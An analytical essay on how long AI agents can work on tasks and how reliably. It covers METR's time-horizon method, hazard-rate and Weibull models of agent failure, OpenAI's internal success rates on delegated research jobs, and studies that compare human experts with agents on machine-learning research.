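There is some evidence that success rates multiply like this. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) cites MATH², a mathematics benchmark whose problems each combine several skills. Models' success rates on these problems were close to the product of their success rates on the separate skills. For example, a model that succeeds 80% of the time on one skill and 70% on another would solve about 56% of the problems that need both.

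### From steps to hours

Most research tasks have no natural count of steps. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, uses time instead. The hazard rate is the chance of failing per unit of time, given no failure so far. The survival curve, S(t), is the chance of getting through a task of length t without failing. If the hazard rate has a constant value λ, then S(t) = e^(−λt), so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. That chance falls to 50% at the half-life, ln(2)/λ, which is about 69 minutes for a hazard rate of 1% per minute.

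In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) of the University of Oxford applied this model to METR's tests of agents on software tasks, measuring the hazard per minute of human work regardless of how fast the agent ran. Ord found that a constant hazard fitted the success rates about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. In this model, an agent's half-life is its 50% time horizon. Its 80% horizon is about a third as long, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long.

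Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, meaning it succeeded half the time on tasks that take humans that long. Its 80% horizon was 15 minutes. If the chance of failure were constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He did not formally compare the two curves and called his results "merely suggestive".

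The model explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't produce two days' work just by working a second day. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's part, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

People's success rates did not fit a constant hazard rate. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord says a constant hazard rate would predict 6.25% for 12-hour tasks, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be 0.4%, and people exceeded it by much more than he reported.

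### A lower hazard on longer tasks

In a January blog post, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change with time. The curve is S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k), where T is the 50% horizon and k is the shape. The hazard is constant when k = 1, rises over time when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. At k = 0.6, for example, the hazard drops by 24% each time t doubles.

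Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis on February 4, 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He noted that a curve with an extra parameter always fits better, but he was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He gives about 0.6 as the typical value for agents.

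Newer models had a lower hazard at every length, but their k was not clearly closer to the human value. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception, because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was only average. Its k was similar to that of other agents, which he found puzzling.

The shape matters a great deal away from the 50% horizon. Suppose two agents and a person all succeed half the time on 4-hour tasks:

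| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Person (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The typical agent is more reliable than the person on tasks shorter than 4 hours and less reliable on longer ones. If these curves are right, an agent that matches people on 4-hour tasks does worse than them on 40-hour tasks, which is the opposite of what we would expect if machines had an advantage on long tasks because they don't tire.

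The human value of 0.37 is uncertain, though. It pools results from people of different ability, and Ord pointed out in 2025 that pooling alone can make a curve fall more slowly, because the strongest people account for most of the successes on long tasks. METR also reports that its contractors often failed for reasons irrelevant to the task. Such failures lower success even on short tasks, where people would otherwise almost always succeed, and a Weibull curve can fit that only with a lower k.

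### Long tasks are different tasks

The curves compare success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, so they don't show when an agent went wrong during an eight-hour task. They therefore don't establish Hamilton's conclusion that models get better as a task goes on, a claim Ord also makes in the title of his retraction.

Suppose half the tasks at every length are routine for an agent and half are tricky. The agent's hazard is constant within each kind, with a half-life of 16 hours on routine tasks and 1 hour on tricky ones.

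| Task length | Success on routine tasks | Success on tricky tasks | Average | Prediction from a single constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 34% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 12% |

The average falls slowly because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are routine. A Weibull curve fitted to the averages would have a k well below 1, even though the hazard is constant within each task. Ord warned of this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

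On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If GPT-5 can't do the tasks it always failed, it will not complete more than about two-thirds of the total, however many attempts it gets.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steeply. A constant hazard with a half-life of 30 minutes would cut success from 95% on 2-minute tasks to 50% on 30-minute tasks. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than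 extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any Weibull curve with k at or below 1, whatever the data, could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard but differ in difficulty, or even from tasks in which the hazard rises. When Zhao simulated tasks of varied difficulty with a constant hazard, the fitted k was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's values for the best models. Hamilton's estimates therefore can't establish that the hazard falls during a task.

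Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information about how the hazard changes during it. METR (2026) says in a March note that it typically has each model try each task eight times. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard. To succeed in two runs of a one-hour task, the agent must work for two hours without a fatal error, so its chance is the same as in one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard falls during a task, both short runs include the opening hour, when the hazard is highest, so succeeding twice is as hard as completing a single task longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, succeeding twice is as hard as completing a single task shorter than two hours.

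With this test, Zhao found no model with a clearly falling hazard. For the median leading model in METR's newer data, two runs of a one-hour task were about as hard as one 1.4-hour task, which suggests a rising hazard. The results for all five leading models in the older data were inconsistent with a hazard that is constant or falls on average. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the results were unclear for all ten leading models in the newer data.

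The method assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. It also treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks contain harder problems, the results could mean only that difficulty grows faster than the time people need. To test this, researchers would need to run agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths. The paper is new and has a single author, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and checked it personally.

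### Mistakes that someone catches

Real work rarely fails at the first error. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and undoes 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. The task length at which it has a 50% chance of success then rises from 69 steps to 693. Catching 99% of errors would raise it to about 6,930.

The size of this gain depends on which kinds of error the agent makes. Suppose 0.8% of steps cause a crash, which the agent always notices and repairs, and another 0.2% introduce a bad assumption that it never notices. The chance of success then falls to 50% after about 346 steps, and better handling of crashes can't improve that figure. Checking also takes extra steps and may introduce new errors.

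Hamilton and Ord both suggest that people's slower decline might come from better error correction. But catching the same share of errors throughout a task lowers the hazard without making it fall over time. Error correction would bring k below 1 only if the person caught a larger share later on, perhaps because they understood the project better by then. This is plausible for research, but we can't confirm it from the human curve.

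How much self-conditioning matters also depends on error correction. It makes no difference if the first error is fatal, but when errors can be repaired, an agent that leaves one in its context for long may end up with several to repair. By contrast, accuracy also falls simply because the record gets longer, which raises the chance of an error even in a run with none so far.

The simple formula is too pessimistic when errors occur in bunches. An agent that gets 99% of steps right makes an average of one error in 100 steps. If the errors are independent, 37% of runs contain none. If they always come in groups of ten, perhaps because the agent misread the instructions, only one run in ten contains any errors, and 90% succeed. The average error rate is therefore not enough to predict how often an agent will complete a long task.

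### Why the 99% horizon is unknown

METR models an agent's chance of completing a task of length t with a log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β), where T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time and β sets how steeply success falls. Hamilton compared this curve with a Weibull curve and found that each fit seven models better, with a slight preference for the log-logistic overall. The two curves give nearly the same task lengths for success rates between 20% and 80%, but a researcher who wants to leave an agent unsupervised may need it to succeed 99% of the time.

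According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve does. If the log-logistic curve predicts 99% success on two-minute tasks, the Weibull curve predicts it only on six-second tasks. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that the true figure is deeply uncertain.

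Neither curve is very trustworthy that far from the data. In the 4-hour example, the Weibull curve for a person (k = 0.37) predicts a 99% success rate only for tasks of 0.15 seconds or less, but people can do much longer tasks with 99% reliability.

More data would help, but METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Even 300 tasks would leave some doubt, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks without a failure. Broken or wrongly scored tasks would have to make up far less than 1% of the total. If 2% were impossible because of mistakes in the test, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would have to estimate every 99% horizon as zero. Many of the tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to measure how long people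 take to do them.

Even the 80% horizon is in dispute. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) allowed for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. This gave an estimated 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's 15 minutes. A METR researcher replied that METR's curve already reflects those differences, because METR fits it to attempts at all tasks of each length. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's figures describe only tasks of typical difficulty.

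A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent systems. One possible reason is that Moss included tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a measured time.

How fast the horizons are growing may be easier to know than how long they are. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects the 99% horizon to do the same. In the version of the essay on his own website, Ord infers that the hazard halves each time the horizons double, whatever the curve's shape. That holds for a constant hazard, but halving the hazard of a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 makes every horizon about 3.2 times as long. A researcher deciding whether to delegate a task still needs to know how long the horizon is. METR thinks some tasks are worth automating only at success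 rates of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences and the results are difficult to check.

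## How long a research task can AI complete, and how often?

In METR's tests, the best agents of late 2026 complete tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. At OpenAI, when researchers give agents jobs that would take a person two to four hours, the agents complete fewer than half on their own. Both results appeared in the same week of November, and both may be correct, because the two organizations use different tasks and differ in how they estimate human time and judge success.

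### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR runs an agent several times on each of a set of software and reasoning tasks, and software scores the attempts. METR then fits a log-logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success to the task's length, measured by how long experts take. The method depends on a close link between task length and success. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, METR reported that the time experts take strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

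Each agent's curve depends on its 50% horizon, T, and its steepness, β. METR gives the horizon for any success rate p as T × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At a success rate of 50%, the expression in the first brackets is 1, so the horizon is T. At 80% it is 1/4, so the horizon is a quarter of T if β is 1, and a smaller fraction if β is lower. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is almost 11 times the 80% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.58. Someone could accurately describe this model as handling either five-hour or half-hour tasks, depending on which success rate they used.

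Until March 2026, the fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty term that kept it from finding the best values of T and β. METR's correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The choice of tasks causes much more uncertainty. METR estimates this uncertainty by drawing random samples from its own data (families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task) and refitting the curve to each sample. If a horizon depends on a few families, it varies widely between samples.

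By early 2026 this uncertainty had become very large. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. To locate a model's limit, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's David Rein warned that the estimate really was very noisy, as Lee reports. Over several years, though, the growth is far larger than the noise:

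| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

These are Lee's rounded figures. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks and rose when METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026.

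### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's length as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or a rule of thumb. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the time horizons without that assumption.

Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four programmers try a task. Two finish, in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and the other two give up after 6 hours. Under METR's rule, the task's length is 3 hours, the geometric mean of the successful times. But half the group would have needed more than 6 hours, so the typical time is at least 4.5 hours. Assigning the task a longer length doesn't change the agent's results, so the agent's time horizon rises. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

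A systematic error would matter more. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because doubling the length of every task doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate.

METR could still be underestimating the recent growth rate if it gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because their times would make the longest tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

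Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed an extremely small and biased sample of its own peers. A small sample makes the task lengths less certain, but the bias probably doesn't exaggerate what AI can do. If METR's peers are faster than most programmers, a task they finish in an hour would take most programmers longer, so the time horizons would be too short.

### The November update

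On November 20, METR published a new version of its chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suites. The previous suite, Time Horizon 1.1, had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year. Faisal gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, but METR (2026) puts it at around seven, which would mean growth of a little over threefold a year.

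The new figure fits reasonably well with the older measurements. Going from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, would mean a doubling about every four months. This is only a rough check, because the two horizons come from different suites. That growth is also faster than Cotra expected. In January she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours. By March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

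Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as they were for the longest tasks in the old one. Paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task would be slow and expensive. But errors in these estimates could distort the trend as well as the horizons. If METR overestimated the human times for only the longest tasks, recent models' horizons would be too long, while those of older models, which never completed such tasks, would not change.

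Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading any time horizon together with plots that show how well human time tracks difficulty for AI, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. In METR's earlier data, that relationship was steady for tasks longer than 30 minutes, but it may not hold for tasks that take a week.

### When nobody can check the answer automatically

Progress has been fastest on work that software can check. Developers train models on such work by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. This is hard to do when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress in AI capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

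METR's update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research. METR's staff scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

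Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few tasks like this, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

Designing an evaluation is real research work, and the people who scored the proposals know what they need, so this test is more realistic than most. It is also strict, because many ideas from human researchers would presumably fail it too. The fairest comparison would mix human and AI proposals and hide which was which. For the philosophical arguments, human scorers have an advantage if the correct scores come from other people's judgments.

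Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. A model can have a time horizon of a week on software tasks and still do poorly on these tests. A programming task can take a person a week because it has many parts, each with a test that shows whether it works. Choosing a research question may take an afternoon, and the researcher may not find out until a year later that it was a bad choice.

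### What OpenAI measured on its researchers' own jobs

A company can measure agents' success on real work by looking at the jobs its staff give them. OpenAI published two reports of this kind in 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November.

According to the November report, agents succeeded on their own at 46% of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On jobs of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work made a large difference:

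| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models for users | 25% |

The second and fourth figures come from the Russian technology site iXBT, which covered the same report in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

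Of these jobs, the agents did best at watching training runs, which is the most like Mackworth's clock test, in which people soon began to miss signals. This fits the idea that machines have an advantage in long, monotonous work, but the agents still failed one monitoring job in five, and OpenAI gives no success rate for people on the same jobs. A run that lasts all night may also need only a few minutes of attention at a time, so success at monitoring doesn't show that an agent can sustain a long chain of reasoning.

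In these reports, OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The success rates cover only the jobs these people chose to delegate, which may be quite different from the work they kept.

### How OpenAI graded the jobs

In the September report, OpenAI assessed the jobs with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records into categories. It grouped the jobs by the estimated time a person would take and included only those whose outcome it could determine. Naam, a critic of AI forecasts, notes that the November report uses an updated method, so small differences between the two reports may not be meaningful.

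Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change a success rate considerably. Suppose that of 200 jobs, 46 clearly succeeded, 54 clearly failed and 100 had an unclear outcome. Excluding the unclear jobs gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23%, if they all failed, to 73%, if they all succeeded. Unclear outcomes are probably more common in exploratory work than in fixing a broken script. A rate that excludes them would then mainly describe the easily checked part of research, much as METR's task suites do.

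An AI grader also makes mistakes, which matter most when the success rate is high. If a grader misjudges one job in ten, an agent that succeeds on 40 of 100 jobs will appear to succeed on 42, because the grader passes 36 of the successes and 6 of the failures. An agent that succeeds on 90 will appear to succeed on only 82. An agent could therefore be more reliable on short jobs, where it rarely fails, than its measured success rate suggests.

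### More capable agents or a different mix of jobs?

OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). An example with only two kinds of job shows how large this effect could be. The first two rows use OpenAI's success rates for monitoring and for code that runs models, and everything else is invented.

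| | Monitoring's share of jobs | Success at monitoring | Success at coding | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Same agent, more monitoring | 40% | 79% | 25% | 47% |
| Better agent, original mix | 10% | 89% | 35% | 40% |

In the second row, the overall rate rises by 17 percentage points although the agent has not improved. The better agent in the third row has a lower overall rate than the agent in the second, because most of its jobs are difficult.

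The change in delegation could have pushed OpenAI's figures in either direction. Researchers may have learned which jobs agents do badly and stopped delegating them, which would exaggerate the improvement. Or they may have delegated more ambitious jobs as the agents improved, which would understate it. The September report somewhat supports the second possibility, since it says researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting jobs by estimated length removes some of this effect, but two three-hour jobs can differ greatly in difficulty.

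Running old and new models on the same saved set of jobs would answer the question. METR can do this because its tasks stay the same from one model to the next, while a company's projects and code keep changing.

### How often people stepped in

In the September report, OpenAI says that in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months, a person intervened at least once during the task to correct or instruct the agent. Agents needed more intervention as tasks became more complex.

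A researcher may intervene to stop an agent from wasting hours, to supply a file location that should have been in the original request, or to correct a mistake the agent would have fixed on its own minutes later. An agent that people rarely interrupt could therefore have a higher unaided success rate than a closely supervised one, even if the two are equally capable.

How often people intervene also qualifies OpenAI's claim to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because a person directs the work, agents can meet this standard even if they fail most four-to-eight-hour jobs on their own. But that person must stay available, so an agent that can run all night may get stuck at midnight and wait until morning for help.

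### Naam's argument that the real horizon is minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that charts of time horizons badly misrepresent what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on jobs that are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period.

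Naam compares these figures with what METR's trend would predict. Because METR had not tested all the latest models, he predicts horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score for a model's general ability. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each increase of about five ECI points. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam says that *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of extremely fast AI progress, overestimates real-world task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

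He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, each gain in test scores brings a smaller increase in the work AI can complete.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. The calculation below assumes that all jobs in a group have the same length, the geometric mean of the group's limits (2.8 hours for the shorter jobs and 5.7 hours for the longer ones). It then draws the type of curve METR uses through the two points.

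| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour jobs | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour jobs | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure in the last row matches Naam's partly by luck, because his includes an upward adjustment for problems that were not the agents' fault. The calculation supports his general point that the 80% horizon at OpenAI is a matter of minutes. It also shows the slow growth he describes, at least at 80%. The 50% horizon, however, more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months.

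The 80% horizon is also much more sensitive to small errors than the 50% horizon. If success on the longer jobs in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would rise only from 2 hours 13 minutes to 2 hours 21 minutes. Data on short jobs would make the 80% estimate more reliable. Without them, the curve has to extend from jobs of several hours down to jobs of a few minutes, so the estimate depends largely on the curve's slope.

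### How much of the gap is real?

Some of the 33-fold gap comes from the prediction, which implies a horizon of almost nine hours (33 times the 16 minutes at OpenAI). In the version of METR's chart that Naam reproduces, the longest measured 80% horizon is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is only 15 times the OpenAI figure. That ratio is probably too low, because Mythos Preview dates from early 2026 and OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October.

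The extrapolation forecast test results well. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used an index of this kind in a chart estimating that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's November result of about a working week is close to that. Naam criticizes Todd's chart. He accepts that such charts may be right about the benchmark but objects to treating the benchmark as a measure of real work.

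The gap between METR's and OpenAI's figures is smaller at a 50% success rate, but it remains. If METR's working week refers to its usual 50% rate, it is about 18 times the 2 hours and 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's figures. A 50% rate may be good enough when failures are easy to spot, but even 80% is too low if an error would end up in a paper unnoticed. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a chart of 50% horizons does not address reliability at all, and that a software engineer's real job may involve overseeing projects for months or years.

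The people whose times define the task lengths may also differ. METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam notes that an expert on the problem might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to someone like its own researchers, who know their code very well, a 16-minute job could take one of METR's contractors up to 160 minutes, and the gap would fall from 33-fold to about threefold. If the estimates refer to any competent programmer, this correction doesn't apply. How well the classifier's typical person knows the code could therefore affect the comparison more than any other factor.

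Unclear and impossible requests make agents at work look worse than agents in a test, because METR selects tasks that someone can complete and score. If 10% of the requests at OpenAI were impossible, perhaps because the data no longer exist, no agent could succeed more than 90% of the time. On the rough October curve above, counting only the possible requests would then lengthen the 80% horizon from about 16 to 32 minutes and the 50% horizon by about a third. Naam adjusted for this kind of problem and for faults in the agents' tools, and found that the adjustments didn't change his conclusions much.

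Errors in the human times could add another factor of about two in either direction, if ErnestScribbler's estimate for METR's tasks also applies here. Together, these corrections could account for the whole gap, but only if nearly all of them were large and in the same direction. It seems more likely that they explain much of the gap and that agents really do worse on everyday research jobs than on METR's tasks of the same length.

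METR's original paper gives reasons to expect this. In passages that Witkin quotes, it lists systematic differences between METR's tasks and real ones. Software can score all of METR's tasks, which limits how open-ended they can be and how much judgment they require. None involves coordinating or competing with others, few require using a limited resource economically, and few involve mistakes with severe consequences. A researcher at OpenAI faces all of these complications when an experiment shares computers with other teams and a wrong setting can ruin an expensive run.

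METR also acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents succeed less often when a person judges the whole result than when automatic tests do. A program may pass every test and still be too confusing for a colleague to use. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI similarly reported in November, based on its own data, that its models do worse on the jobs its employees assign than on the tasks in METR's original suite.

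A more direct test would use a few hundred jobs that researchers had already delegated, with the code and data saved as they were at the time. For each job, the testers would pay both a newcomer and someone who knew the project to attempt it. Agents could then attempt the same jobs several times without help, and people who didn't know who or what had produced each result could judge them. This would show how much longer the newcomers took and how many requests nobody could complete, both of which are guesses in the present comparison.

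## Given the same hours, who gets further?

To measure how much people and AI agents would each gain from more time, researchers have to give them the same problem and compare their scores after different amounts of time. A success rate on a fixed task doesn't show this. Two studies of machine learning research made this comparison, both with AI models from 2024.

### People against the agents of 2024

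*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%.

Who scored higher depended on how much time both sides had. With a total of 2 hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With 8 hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

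The study used best-of-k, which counts only the best of several attempts, so 32 hours for people means the best of four eight-hour attempts, mostly by different experts, rather than 32 hours of work by one person. An agent could divide the same total into 16 two-hour attempts or 64 half-hour ones. Some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour ones (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, *OWE-Bench*, 2026).

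When an agent's time is split into separate attempts and only the best score counts, scores level off even if the agent would have kept improving in a single long run. If scores follow a normal curve, the best of 4 attempts is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 above, and the best of 64 is 2.3 above, so each fourfold increase in time adds less than the one before.

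Four experts probably differ more from one another than four runs of the same model do, so picking the best attempt helps the experts more. The experts' twofold lead at 32 hours partly reflects this variation, and it doesn't show what one expert would achieve with four days on a problem.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested longer continuous efforts to replicate machine learning papers from scratch by writing the code and running the experiments. A language model graded the results against a detailed checklist that each paper's authors had helped to write. Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning took part, with three attempts at each of four papers. After a week, the researchers extended only the best attempt at each paper. OpenAI's o1 model worked on the same papers for 36 hours.

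The o1 agent started faster, but its score mostly leveled off after the first hour. People's scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and passed o1's after 24 hours. On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, they scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

The test conditions favored the people. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and their score was the best of three attempts, while o1's was an average over three runs. They also had 12 more hours, although o1's score had been flat for so long that more time would probably have added little.

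The people also took much longer in calendar time to work the same number of hours. They worked part-time over four weeks, so someone who spread 48 hours evenly would reach the 24th hour after two weeks. An agent can finish 36 hours of work in a day and a half, so o1 would have led for about two weeks of calendar time. It could work through the night, but that helped little once its score had stopped rising.

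Both results are now out of date, because the best agents of late 2026 complete far longer tasks on METR's tests than o1 did. People may still overtake a current agent given enough time, but neither study can show this.

### Newer studies, without people

Four larger studies from the second half of 2026 followed agents over several hours of work. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) had six models improve the software that trains and runs AI systems. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models three times each on 36 research and engineering tasks, for a total of 756 runs. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models complete varied tasks by typing commands, such as repairing an analysis of climate data. Cole and colleagues tested 14 models on engineering problems, including the design of an electric aircraft.

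| Study | Tasks | Time per attempt | People who attempted the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours for people, various for agents | 61 |
| PaperBench, human comparison | 4 | Up to 48 hours for people, 36 for o1 | 8 |
| Infrathon | 25 | 12 or 24 hours | None |
| Beyond Final Scores | 36 | 2 to 12 hours | None |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77 | 3 hours | None |
| OWE-Bench | 26 | 4 to 18 hours | None |

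The newer studies include human work only as a finished product, such as an existing program or an expert's reference solution. In one Infrathon task, Claude Opus 5.5 spent 24 hours on a program that compresses the working memory of a video-generating model. Its program achieved 19.9-fold compression, compared with 6.8-fold for one that human researchers had designed, and the video quality was better. This result doesn't show who would get further in the same hours, because Hu and colleagues don't compare the hours each side spent, and the agent could draw on the researchers' published work.

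### Do agents still level off?

Current agents keep improving for much longer than o1 did. In Infrathon, 135 of the 150 runs improved on their best score in the second half of a 12- or 24-hour budget. That count includes even tiny improvements, however. Among runs that already had a positive score at the halfway point, the median gain was 3%, although 33 runs gained more than 10%.

Gains came later on larger tasks. The typical run needed 41% of its budget to reach 90% of its final score when the task was to speed up a whole system for training or running models, compared with 25% when the task was to speed up a single operation.

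An agent may still improve after its score has been flat for a long time. In 51 Infrathon runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of its budget without one. On the video task, Qwen 3.8 Flash's score stayed at 6.05 for almost seven hours and then reached 8.58. Such jumps come at different times in different runs, so an average over many runs rises gradually and hides them.

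In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, the average score rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 after three hours, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 37 of the 77 tasks (scoring at least 0.95). Across all the models, 42% of solutions came after the first hour, but Astra found 35 of its 37 in the first hour, so the extra time mainly helped slower models.

Scores can also fall if an agent is scored on its latest version, because it may overwrite good work. In 65 of these three-hour runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at an earlier checkpoint, most often in games and puzzles. In the 36-task study, Claude Opus 4.7's final versions kept 98% of its best score on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's kept 80%.

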